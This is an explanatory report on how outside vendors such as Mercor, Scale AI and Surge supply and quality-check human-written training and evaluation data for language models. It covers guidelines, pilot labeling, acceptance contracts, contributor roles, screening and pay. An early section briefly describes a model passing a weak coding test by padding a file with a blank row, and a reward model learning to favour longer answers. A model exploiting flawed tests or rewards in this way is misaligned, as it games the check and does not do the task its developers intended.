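# Quality control and annotation by outside contractors for language-model training and evaluation data

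## Who supplies the data and what they produce

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from web text, books and computer code. Developers then train the models to follow instructions and complete tasks in a further stage called post-training, much of which uses material that people write or judge for the purpose. People also write many of the tests used to compare models. AI developers employ some of these people directly, but they buy much of the work from outside companies that recruit freelancers, often thousands at a time, and deliver the finished data.

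The client is the AI developer or research group that orders the data. The vendor is the company that recruits the workforce, manages the work and delivers the result. A contributor is any contractor who works on the data. Some contributors write new material, some label or rank existing material, and some check other contributors' work. An item is one unit of data, such as a question and its answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers run on several models to compare them.

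### What contributors make

The simplest product is a written answer for a model to imitate. A contributor takes a prompt, say "What is a break clause?", and writes the reply a good model should give: "It lets you or your landlord end the lease early, on the terms it sets out." The developer then trains the model on such answers through supervised fine-tuning, which makes each word of the contributor's text more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. This method does not check whether the text is true. If a contributor invents a statute, training makes that invention more probable too, and if many contributors do so, the model may well start citing other laws that do not exist.

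To record a preference, a contributor reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one. For example, if the prompt asks for a quick supper without eggs, and answer A suggests an omelette while answer B suggests lentil soup, the contributor picks B. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score *r*. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer B to A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

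If nine in ten careful readers prefer answer B, the score gap that fits their preferences is about 2.2. If inattentive contributors then flip one label in ten at random, B's share drops to 82 percent and the gap to about 1.5, which still favors B. A shared habit does more damage than random carelessness. If contributors tend to pick the longer answer without reading either, the reward model scores longer answers higher, and the language model learns to write needlessly long ones.

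A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an open-ended answer. If a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen for back pain, a doctor might write a rubric that adds 5 points for warning of bleeding, adds 3 for sending the patient to a doctor or pharmacist, and subtracts 4 for recommending a dose. A grader, usually another language model, checks each criterion, adds up the points and divides by the 8 available. Developers use these scores in testing and as the reward in training. An omission in a rubric can do as much harm as a mistake. Without the last criterion, an answer that meets the first two but also recommends a dose would get full marks instead of half.

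Some tasks can be graded automatically, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, a task might read "The export button drops the last row of the table; fix it" and come with a copy of the program and a test that exports a ten-row table and counts the rows. This test is poor because a model can pass it by padding the file with a blank tenth row, and training then strengthens that trick. A test can also reject sound repairs, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentions. Vendors now build whole imitation workplaces for such tasks. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, bought a start-up called Deeptune in July 2026. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in, according to Mercor's chief executive,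 Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

The last product is the benchmark question, such as "In how many distinct ways can one arrange the letters of BANANA?", with 60 as the answer. If the author forgot about the repeated letters and entered 720, every model that answers correctly loses a point. The error misleads anyone who relies on the score, but it should not make any model worse, since developers are not supposed to train on benchmark questions. If the key to a 100-question benchmark has five wrong answers, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95. A model that scores 97 must have given at least two of the wrong answers, either because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers or because it saw the answers in training.

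Vendors build benchmarks for clients and also publish them under their own names. Surge AI worked with OpenAI on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. A year later, Mercor released APEX-Agents, which tests models on work from consulting, banking and law.

### Three kinds of supplier

On an open crowd platform, anyone who registers can do small tasks and be paid for each one. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, established this model. Toloka began as a similar platform inside the Russian search company Yandex and later added vetted specialists. Remotasks, which Scale AI set up in 2017 to label images and data for self-driving cars, is also similar. The platform does little beyond providing workers and handling payment, so whoever posts the task has to write clear instructions,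 set the price and separate good work from bad.

A managed team is a more stable workforce that the vendor trains and supervises, while the client buys the labels. Sama, which Leila Janah founded as a non-profit in 2008, broke large projects into small tasks and gave them to staff in East Africa who had received a few weeks of training. Because the same people stay on the project, supervisors can correct a misunderstanding once and expect the correction to last. However, people who trained together can also share a misunderstanding, in which case they agree on the wrong label.

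Expert marketplaces recruit people for what they already know and match them to projects. Mercor began by matching freelance programmers in India with American companies and now recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for language-model work, looks for advanced degrees, industry experience and native command of a language. Clients pay for judgment that their own staff may lack and therefore may be unable to check.

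Vendors do not fit neatly into single categories. Scale AI has run a crowd platform and an expert platform at the same time. Surge AI recruits contributors through a site called DataAnnotation, has them work in its own software and sells the client finished data, so it falls somewhere between a marketplace and a managed team. A buyer therefore learns more from asking who will staff a particular project than from the vendor's description of itself.

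### Size and workforce

These companies are private, and most figures for them come from press reports or their own announcements. Surge had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024 and Scale about $870 million, though Scale also sells software and works for governments. Mercor, founded in 2023, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. That figure comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information based on a financial document. About 91 percent of the total came from companies that build general-purpose models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

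Investors expect vendors of training data to grow. In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Snorkel AI, a smaller vendor, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, September 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

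Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid" to train models, but in October 2025 the company said it managed 30,000 contractors. A year of growth can't plausibly explain the difference. The revenue figures also make five million paid workers implausible, since two-thirds of $614 million spread over that many people is about $80 each for six months. The larger number probably counts everyone who has ever signed up. It gives some indication of how quickly Mercor could find a specialist, such as a Portuguese-speaking tax accountant, but very little of how many people are working on any given day.

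Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge had contracted with more than a million labelers. The company had about 110 employees that year. Even if only one labeler in a hundred was active at a time, there would be about 90 active labelers per employee, and not every employee checks their work. Mercor, with about 400 employees in 2026, is in a similar position. Staff at such companies can read only a small part of the work submitted, so other contributors or software must do most of the checking.

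Scale has been shrinking. It cut about 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff, and 500 contractors in July 2025, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. A year later it appointed Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointment as a turn towards business customers. In early December 2026 Scale laid off dozens more people, from the team that serves the leading AI developers. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

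Sama is closing. In 2026 Meta ended its contract with the company after reports that Sama's workers had been viewing private footage from Meta's camera glasses; Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. In April, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the planned layoffs. On November 9, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported, based on a letter to creditors, that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Former content moderators had been suing it in Kenya since 2022 over pay and working conditions. Once Sama has dissolved, clients that still use its data may be unable to find out how a doubtful batch was produced, unless they obtained the records with the data.

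### Why clients outsource, and why they now pay for experts

Hiring all these people directly is unattractive to a client mostly because its needs are short-term and change from project to project. One project may need forty radiologists for three weeks, and the next may need people who have closed the books of a mid-sized company. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. A vendor can spread the cost of finding and screening such people over several clients, and it also handles contracts and payments in many countries.

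Workers have sued Scale and Surge, alleging that the companies wrongly treated them as independent contractors rather than employees. The case against Surge dates from May 2025 and had no public ruling or settlement by November 2026.

In exchange, the client can no longer see how the items are made, only the delivered items and whatever statistics the vendor chooses to share. The vendor may also have a financial incentive to limit review. If two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, a second paid review of every item has to come out of the remaining third, unless the client pays for it separately. This is an inference from Mercor's reported accounts, which don't show that Mercor skimps on review, but it is a good reason for a client to specify the amount of checking in the contract.

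The work that clients buy has also changed. Much of it used to be short judgments that almost anyone could make, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian or a comment is abusive. OpenAI once had toxic text labeled by Sama's workers in Kenya, who earned less than $2 an hour. Models can now make many such judgments themselves, and untrained readers often cannot spot the mistakes that models still make. For example, two answers about the tax treatment of a cross-border merger may both read well, and it takes a tax lawyer to notice that one of them is wrong.

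A preference label covers one pair of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may attempt the same task dozens of times, and the same rubric or test grades every attempt. A client can therefore reasonably pay a specialist for several hours of work on a single item. An error in a rubric also does more harm than an error in a label, because it can affect the grading of every attempt.

The clearest statement of the shift from a buyer is in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), where an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been looking for other providers of more specialized data for its more advanced models. Surge made a similar move, from search, recommendation and content moderation to fields such as medicine and law. The growth or decline of individual vendors is weaker evidence because it can have other causes. Sama blamed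 lawsuits for its end, but it had also lost a contract beforehand. Scale's decline has at least two possible causes, the shift in demand and Meta's purchase of 49 percent of the company. OpenAI finished cutting ties with Scale only after that purchase, but the spokesperson said the process had begun earlier. Some of the growth at Mercor and Surge may be work that left Scale.

It is less certain how long the demand for experts will last. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect simulated software environments to replace human feedback for certain purposes, since a model can be trained in them without a person judging each attempt. People would still have to design many of the tasks and decide what counts as success. Mercor has told investors that by 2028 it expects to earn more revenue from start-ups and large ordinary companies than from model developers. If so, many of the clients will be banks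 and software firms with far less practice than an AI laboratory at telling a good item from a bad one.

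## Writing the instructions and testing them on a small batch

Most contributors never speak to the client. They learn what the client wants from the guidelines, the written instructions that define a correct item or label. If the guidelines leave a question open, each contributor answers it alone, and the client may find out only when the data arrives.

### Turning an aim into rules

Guidelines should start with the construct, meaning the ability or quality that the data is supposed to measure or teach. Suppose a bank wants to test whether models are "good at tax advice". That could mean knowing the current rates or noticing that a customer has left out a vital fact. Contributors who are told only that the questions should be hard will probably write about obscure exemptions, and the benchmark will then measure memory for exemptions. Such a benchmark would have low construct validity, the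 term that *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, uses for the degree to which a score supports claims about its target.

Annotators, the contributors who label or grade existing material, also need to know what the labels are for. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists who supply, use or study labeled data for self-driving cars for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. One reported that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the data would train. Another described requirements that pass through several companies and reach the annotators incomplete or altered. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, and labeling road images differs from grading chatbot answers, but a language-model vendor also sits between client and contributor.

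A label definition has to settle borderline cases. In the same interviews, a researcher recalled a project whose annotators had to mark "relevant" pedestrians without a strict rule for relevance, so it was unclear whether someone on a scooter counted. Such gaps are harder to notice in text. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm. Some preferred replies with the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. The annotators fell back on what they knew because the instructions were underspecified, and nothing suggests that they were careless.

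Worked examples show how to apply a definition. Mu and colleagues give a simplified scoring rule for requests that the model should refuse outright. A short apology with a statement of inability scores 7, minus a point for each undesirable quality such as judgmental language, and a refusal that contains the forbidden material scores 1. A reply that apologizes, declines and then calls the request disgusting therefore scores 6. The right score for a polite refusal without an apology is less clear, and one example would probably settle it faster than another paragraph of definition.

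The guidelines should also list the tools that contributors may use. Web access changes how hard a benchmark question seems to the person checking it, and a ban on chatbots has to address borderline cases, such as a grammar checker that rewrites whole sentences.

Grounds for rejection help a reviewer decide when to discard an item instead of repairing it. For *SupChain-Bench*, a test of models on supply-chain work, Guan, Liu and Cao (2026) told annotators to correct unclear wording but reject any item with an unverifiable claim, an ambiguity or an inconsistency. The annotators were in-house employees who knew the field, and all of them had to approve an item for it to be kept. Outside contractors would probably need examples of each ground, because one person might correct wording as unclear that another would reject as ambiguous.

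All of this makes the document longer. A specialist at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand their task. Putting general rules first and exceptions after them lets a contributor with an ordinary item stop reading early.

### When criteria conflict: the InstructGPT instructions

If guidelines list several criteria without ranking them, each annotator has to decide which matters most. OpenAI had to address this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write answers and rank the model's outputs. The researchers had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations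 because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Using the reversed order in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which the researchers left to future work.

The evaluation instructions explain how to rank outputs when helpfulness conflicts with truthfulness or harmlessness. In most cases the more truthful and harmless output ranks higher. The more helpful output ranks higher only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is outside high-stakes domains such as loan applications or medical advice. If two outputs are similarly helpful but fail in different ways, the annotator gives the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or marks a tie if the task does not make clear which one that is.

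A user might ask for help with a loan application and get two answers. One covers every section but gets a small detail about proof of income wrong. The other is accurate but so brief that it barely helps. An annotator would pick the first under the training instructions and the second under the evaluation instructions, even though their opinion of each answer hasn't changed. If the user had asked for help preparing a pub quiz, the annotator would pick the first under both sets of instructions.

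Early in the project, OpenAI also had annotators mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with questions an annotator can answer from the text itself, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Because of such changes, some prompts have no label in some fields. The researchers also amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. A shared chat room is manageable with 40 people, but a vendor with thousands of contributors needs a slower and more formal route for questions, so it has more reason to find the confusing parts of the instructions before the work starts.

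### The pilot cycle

In a pilot, several people independently label the same small batch. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 samples. *EvidenceOutcomes* (Zhou, Newbury and colleagues, 2025), which marked the outcomes of clinical trials in medical abstracts, used successive batches of 10, 30 and 92. The batch should contain ordinary items and some that the guideline writers expect to cause trouble. For rubrics, these may be the criteria that call for critical analysis. In *Autorubric* (2026), the disagreement rate was 28 percent on such criteria and 21 percent on those asking for an explanation. The analysis sorted criteria by keyword and doesn't show that rewriting them would help.

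Someone then lists every item on which the labels differ and asks the annotators which rule supports each label. An annotator who rereads the rule and admits to having missed it made a mistake and needs training. If two annotators cite the same sentence for opposite labels, or neither can find a rule that applies, the instructions are unclear or incomplete. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the reference labels may also be wrong.

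Annotators may also disagree because a task, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, draws on their beliefs and experience. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes this from noise, which comes from errors and unclear guidelines, and recommends recording and analyzing such disagreement. A client can still impose a single answer, but should recognize that doing so sets a policy.

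Next, the writers revise the guidelines. Each revision should state a principle that covers similar cases, since a ruling on one item helps only with that item. The annotators then label the batch again, along with some new items, which are needed because people remember the cases they argued about. The cycle can end once a new batch reveals no new ambiguities, even if annotators still make mistakes.

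Even a careful pilot won't reveal every problem with the guidelines. Zhou and colleagues settled on version 1 of theirs after 132 abstracts, then had the annotators do eight more to check that everyone understood it. The next 360 abstracts still caused enough confusion that the team changed three rules and went back over all 500. Under one of the new rules, annotators should include the words "from baseline" only if a phrase such as "change in" is also part of the outcome.

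It is also hard to tell when the instructions are no longer ambiguous. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* argues that its remaining disagreements do not come from unclear guidelines, because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1 percent of items. But I would not expect an unclear rule to produce five different labels.

 Such a rule usually has two plausible readings, so it splits five people three to two, and this figure would miss the split.

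### One vague criterion, rewritten

Suppose the guidelines for a preference task include the line "The answer should be concise." A user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A is "Six minutes." Answer B is "Six minutes in boiling water if the egg comes straight from the fridge, then a minute in cold water so that it stops cooking."

Of six annotators, three pick A because they take "concise" to mean using the fewest words. The other three take it to mean wasting no words, and they pick B because everything in it is useful and A leaves things out. Both readings are defensible, and more training on the same instruction won't reconcile them. People also differ in taste, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want.

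An even split tells the reward model nothing about which answer is better. A vendor that drills its whole team in the first reading would get perfect agreement, and the model would learn to be curt. The client therefore has to choose a reading, and the rewritten rule might be:

> Compare each answer with what the user asked. A sentence or phrase is unnecessary if the user could act just as well without it. This includes repetition and unrequested background, but not a condition that changes the result. Prefer the answer with less unnecessary text, and mark a tie if neither has any. Record factual errors and missing information under their own headings.

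Under this rule, A and B tie on concision, because an egg at room temperature would cook faster and an egg left warm would go on cooking. Annotators can then prefer B because it is more complete. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preference data, uses a similar scale from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose). Its annotators judge length relative to the prompt and separately from correctness, so they can rate a wrong answer as succinct.

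The next batch may well contain an answer that warns about runny eggs during pregnancy. Under the new rule, that warning is surplus because the user can boil the egg just as well without it. If the client wants such warnings, the rule needs an exception.

### The same cycle with model annotators

Researchers now run this cycle with language models in place of some or all of the people. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark disease names in medical abstracts. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its marks that are correct with the share of true mentions it finds. GPT-4o scored 0.36 with a short task description and 0.46 with the original human guidelines. It scored 0.50 after a model revised the guidelines in light of the errors, and 0.58 after a human expert revised them.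 The researchers argue that human annotators learn in training sessions what the guidelines omit, whereas a model must be given it in writing. A contractor who joins after those sessions also needs that information in writing.

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested three model families on three collections of medical text. In each round, a model annotated ten documents, explained the most common type of error, wrote one if-then rule with exceptions and tried again. On the collection of disease abstracts, supplying the human guidelines raised F1 by 0.23 to 0.27, and refining them added 0.01 to 0.03. In one run, a new rule cut a group of missed mentions from seven to one, but refinement also introduced false positives. The researchers acknowledge that ten documents may be too few to reveal important patterns.

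Both experiments relied on existing correct labels, which a new project lacks. *DiZiNER* (2026) instead has a supervisor model revise the instructions wherever several annotator models disagree. The annotators may then converge on the wrong reading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the contested clauses of a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. Editing uncontested clauses instead, as a control, gave better agreement with people on all three datasets, though the differences could be due to chance. A client can guard against a shared misreading by labeling part of the pilot batch itself and comparing its labels with the annotators' labels.

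### Versions and drift

Each revision of the instructions can change what a label means. *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of annotated texts on prion disease, lists several such changes. For example, annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but did under the final guidelines. The team reconciled its labels before release. Otherwise, a model would have been trained on data in which the same word was labeled in some documents but not in others.

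Zhou and colleagues took 140 abstracts from an older collection and labeled them again under their own guidelines, which provides the best evidence that labels are not interchangeable. The two sets of labels shared 606 outcomes, while 650 appeared only in the new set and 695 only in the old. On the same abstracts, a model trained on the new type of label had an F1 of 0.69 against the new labels and 0.26 against the old ones. Different people made the two sets, and the older project relied heavily on Mechanical Turk workers, so the guidelines may not explain the whole gap. A small revision within one project should also do less damage than a switch between two independent sets of guidelines.

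Every item should therefore carry the version number of the guidelines its contributor followed. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) requires this, along with a date and scope for each major rule change. The client should keep the master copy and approve every edit. One specialist at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that the company frequently revises clients' guidelines to improve efficiency. Such revisions may be sensible, but they can leave the client and annotators working from different rules.

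After a rule changes, the safest course is to relabel everything the new rule could affect. If that costs too much, the team can look for the most likely conflicts. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), the team had a model label part of the old data under the refined rules, then selected items to relabel, taking about twice as many where the model disagreed with the old label as where it agreed. This method will tend to miss old labels that are wrong in the same way as the model's.

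Interpretations of the instructions can also drift while the wording stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends choosing a fixed set of items at the start and relabeling it at intervals. In its example, a model's agreement with human consensus falls from 0.61 in August to 0.53 in November, which triggers a warning. The same check works for human annotators if enough time passes for them to forget the items.

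### Acceptance terms

The contract should state what the client will accept before contributors start producing items at scale. A target such as 95 percent accuracy, which one interviewee in the automotive study mentioned, means little unless the contract defines a defect and the unit to count. In a batch of 1,000 questions with ten fields each, requiring 95 percent of questions to be free of defects allows at most 50 faulty questions. If the target applies to fields instead, 500 fields can be wrong, and up to half the questions could contain an error.

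The definition should separate serious defects, such as a wrong answer key or an invented source, from minor ones, such as a typing error, and set a limit for each. It should refer to a specific version of the guidelines. The contract also needs to state how large a sample the client will check and who draws it. The client should draw it at random after delivery, since a vendor that knows which items will be checked can take extra care with those.

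The rework terms should require the vendor to review the whole batch when a sample fails, at its own expense and by a set date. If the client checks 100 of the 1,000 questions and finds eight defective, repairing only those eight leaves about 72 defective questions among the 900 that nobody checked. After the vendor's review, the client should draw a new sample. If the client changed a rule after the work was done, the client should pay for the relabeling.

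The contract should name who decides disputes. If either side decided alone, the client could refuse to pay for sound work or the vendor could approve its own mistakes. A subject expert whom both sides accept in advance can rule on contested items under the version of the instructions in force when the contributor made them, and the ruling can go into the next version as a worked example. Nobody knows before the pilot what error rate is achievable, so the two sides may do best to contract for the pilot separately and set the limits for the main work afterwards.

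## How vendors divide and manage the work

After the client and the vendor agree on instructions and acceptance terms, the vendor has to recruit and train people and assign some of them to check the others' work. The client rarely sees these arrangements, but they affect how long a contributor can spend on an item and how willing a reviewer is to send it back.

### Roles and their limits

Job titles vary between vendors, and on a small project one person may hold several roles. The following division separates the people who produce the data from those who judge it.

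| Role | Sees | May change | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content creator | Guidelines, own items, reviewers' comments | Own items, until submission | Whether to decline a task outside their knowledge |
| Annotator | Guidelines and the item, but no one else's labels | Own labels | Which label fits, or that none does |
| First reviewer | The item and its sources, without the creator's name | Typing errors and small slips | Whether to pass, return or reject an item |
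| Senior reviewer | The item with its full history | Any part of the item, with a recorded reason | Disputes and appeals |
| Quality lead | All items, known-answer items, error rates for each person | How much work gets a second check | Who needs retraining, and whether a batch is fit to deliver |
| Project manager | Progress, hours and costs | Schedule, staffing and pay | Who works on the project, and when |
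| Client's staff | Delivered items, guideline versions, quality statistics | The guidelines | Whether to accept a batch |

Some limits on what people can see help keep judgments independent. An annotator who can see a colleague's label may copy it, and a first reviewer who recognizes a respected name may approve the item without checking it. A senior reviewer, however, needs the item's history, because a dispute may depend on which version of the guidelines was in force.

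The project manager and the quality lead should be different people, because a manager who answers for the deadline and the budget has a strong reason to approve a weak batch. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a joint investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a television producer identified as Chris, described managers at Mercor who grew anxious as deadlines approached and threatened to remove anyone who did not finish tasks quickly enough.

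Control over payments also needs to be separated from other duties, because if one person can choose the contributors, pay them and approve their work, nobody else is well placed to notice a problem. Mercor's leadership accused an early employee, who managed a project for Anthropic, of embezzlement. Forbes reported that he had sent hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses to his father and brother. A former colleague told Gazetteer SF that the project required doctoral-level computer science and that the manager, then 23, had his father do most of it. The colleague added that Mercor's payroll system could not make daily payments, so the manager often paid contractors through Venmo, a payment app, and recorded the sums as special bonuses. These allegations are unproven. Mercor said that its pace of growth requires it to keep revising its policies.

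A project may also need several groups of contributors who never meet. One group writes prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, another grades the rubrics, and a third uses them to grade models' answers. For what Mercor calls world-building, a team of, say, consultants or bankers spends days inventing the documents of a fictional company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centers. A second team uses those slides, meeting notes and forecasts to write tasks that a model fails. If a forecast contains a wrong total, the second team may use it in an answer key. That team needs a way to send the document back to its writers, which is difficult if they have already left the project.

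Contributors also need someone who can answer questions. Lawyers, designers and scientists complained to Dzieza of inexperienced managers who gave contradictory instructions. Chris recalled that people who asked for guidance in the project's Slack chat got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment." Each contributor then had to settle the question alone, even though someone had reported the gap in the guidelines.

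Other projects offer more help. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), the screenwriter Fowler describes waiting in line on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

### One contributor's path

Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist, had lost work in content marketing as AI took over much of it. She answered a LinkedIn post offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour, which led her to Mercor and a required on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin. She closed the page, but a few weeks later, still unemployed, she did the interview, which included specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks after that, Mercor offered her a job if she would sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Some projects also require contributors to pass assessments before they start.

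The monitoring software, Insightful, records what a contributor does on the computer. Chris told Dzieza that it tracked his time to the second and, if he stopped typing for a few minutes, asked whether he had been working. Mercor could deduct time the software classified as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop contributors from using AI to do the work.

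Mercor added Katya to a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours and then went to reviewers elsewhere. Managers called the buyer "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

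Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes later. This time she graded conversations between chatbots and users on criteria such as tone. A third project resembled the first, except that she also had to find prompts the model could not handle. She had the same time per task and was paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose during a project while time limits and pay fell.

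People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and not everyone did badly. One playwright was earning $10,000 a month. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who had expected something more like a full-time job.

### Screening and training

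AI interviewers need no staff time, so a vendor has little reason to limit how many people it interviews. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. An interview can show whether someone talks sensibly about their profession, but it probably shows less about whether they can apply a 30-page set of guidelines, which a trial on real items tests directly.

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *D2VBench*, used a labeling trial to choose annotators for a Chinese benchmark of 10,000 everyday moral dilemmas. Candidates needed a master's degree and a score of at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. They then labeled 50 items, and their labels had to reach a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against those of experts. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of items on which two sets of labels match and *c* is the share that would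 match by chance. With two equally common labels, *c* is 0.5 and a candidate has to match the experts on at least 44 of the 50 items.

The successful candidates studied the theory, discussed difficult cases and did practice rounds, which they could repeat until their agreement was high enough. A final test on 50 items again required a kappa of at least 0.75. In the project itself, two annotators judged whether each scenario was fit for use, and an expert resolved any disagreements.

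On a test as short as 50 items, a candidate who would match the experts on only 80 percent of items in the long run has about a 10 percent chance of matching them on 44 or more. With five attempts on fresh items, the chance of passing at least once is about 42 percent. D2VBench candidates had to pass both before and after training, which makes a lucky pass less likely. A client that relies on a vendor's entry test should ask how many attempts each person had, as well as what the threshold was.

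Testing annotators against expert labels also favors people who think like the experts. This is desirable if the items have correct answers, but more questionable for moral dilemmas, because the annotators it selects may agree with one another on matters that divide the public.

Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, 2025) put more of their effort into training annotators. For a set of Polish language models funded by the country's Ministry of Digital Affairs, they hired more than 50 annotators on employment contracts. Most had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, and those who wrote technical items had degrees in computer science. New annotators trained for four weeks, and the team met weekly. Senior annotators with doctorates reviewed all the items and gave feedback on problems.

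Reviewers who know a language's writing conventions can catch details that other people would miss. In a formal Polish email, the line after the greeting begins with a lowercase letter, while in English it begins with a capital. Early versions of the models switched between the two conventions, and fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to teach them the Polish one. A similar number of emails from contributors who followed the English convention would presumably have taught the models the wrong one just as quickly.

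Training on this scale is practical if annotators stay. The PLLuM annotators produced 47,295 items, or fewer than 950 each on average. If they trained 40 hours a week, their four weeks of training added roughly ten minutes per item. Katya's first project stopped after two days, so the same training would have taken far longer than the work.

Pęzik and colleagues did not calculate agreement scores, because two good emails on the same subject can share almost no sentences. Neither they nor Hao and colleagues compared their annotators with a less thoroughly trained group, so although their procedures are sensible, it is hard to say how much the four weeks or the second test improved the data.

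In a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87 percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey and 15 interviews form the basis of *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The union, which represents people who work for Google's parent company and its contractors, produced the study with its own parent organization, the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, because the union campaigns on behalf of these workers and dissatisfied people may be more likely to answer its survey. Even so, the finding should concern clients who assume their contributors have practised the task.

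The same study lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their jobs, though its summary gives no figure for this. Contributors who don't know how the vendor scores their work have to guess, and they may well conclude that speed matters most, since the time limit is the one standard they can see.

### Tasks outside a contributor's expertise

Even well-trained contributors will meet items they cannot judge. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the rules for raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company whose workers grade answers from Google's Gemini models. Raters had been able to skip a prompt if they lacked the necessary expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. Under the new rules, they could no longer skip prompts for this reason. They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the background.

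Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. A rater with no medical training can indeed tell whether an answer about a rare heart condition is well organized. Contributors who can skip items freely can also avoid slow ones, and the hardest prompts may then go unrated.

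But a rater who can't tell whether the answer is correct has to guess, and will probably give a fluent, confident answer the benefit of the doubt. The note helps only if it stays attached to the rating and someone uses it. A better form would let the rater grade the style and mark accuracy as "cannot judge", which would send the accuracy check to a specialist. The quality lead could then check how often each rater uses the option.

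### Pay, time limits and careful work

Pay varies widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, lists contract roles at Mercor for $20 to $185 an hour and Surge offers of up to $1,000 an hour for start-up chief executives and investors. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, November 2026) describes rates of $100 an hour or more for specialists. The median in the union's survey was $15.

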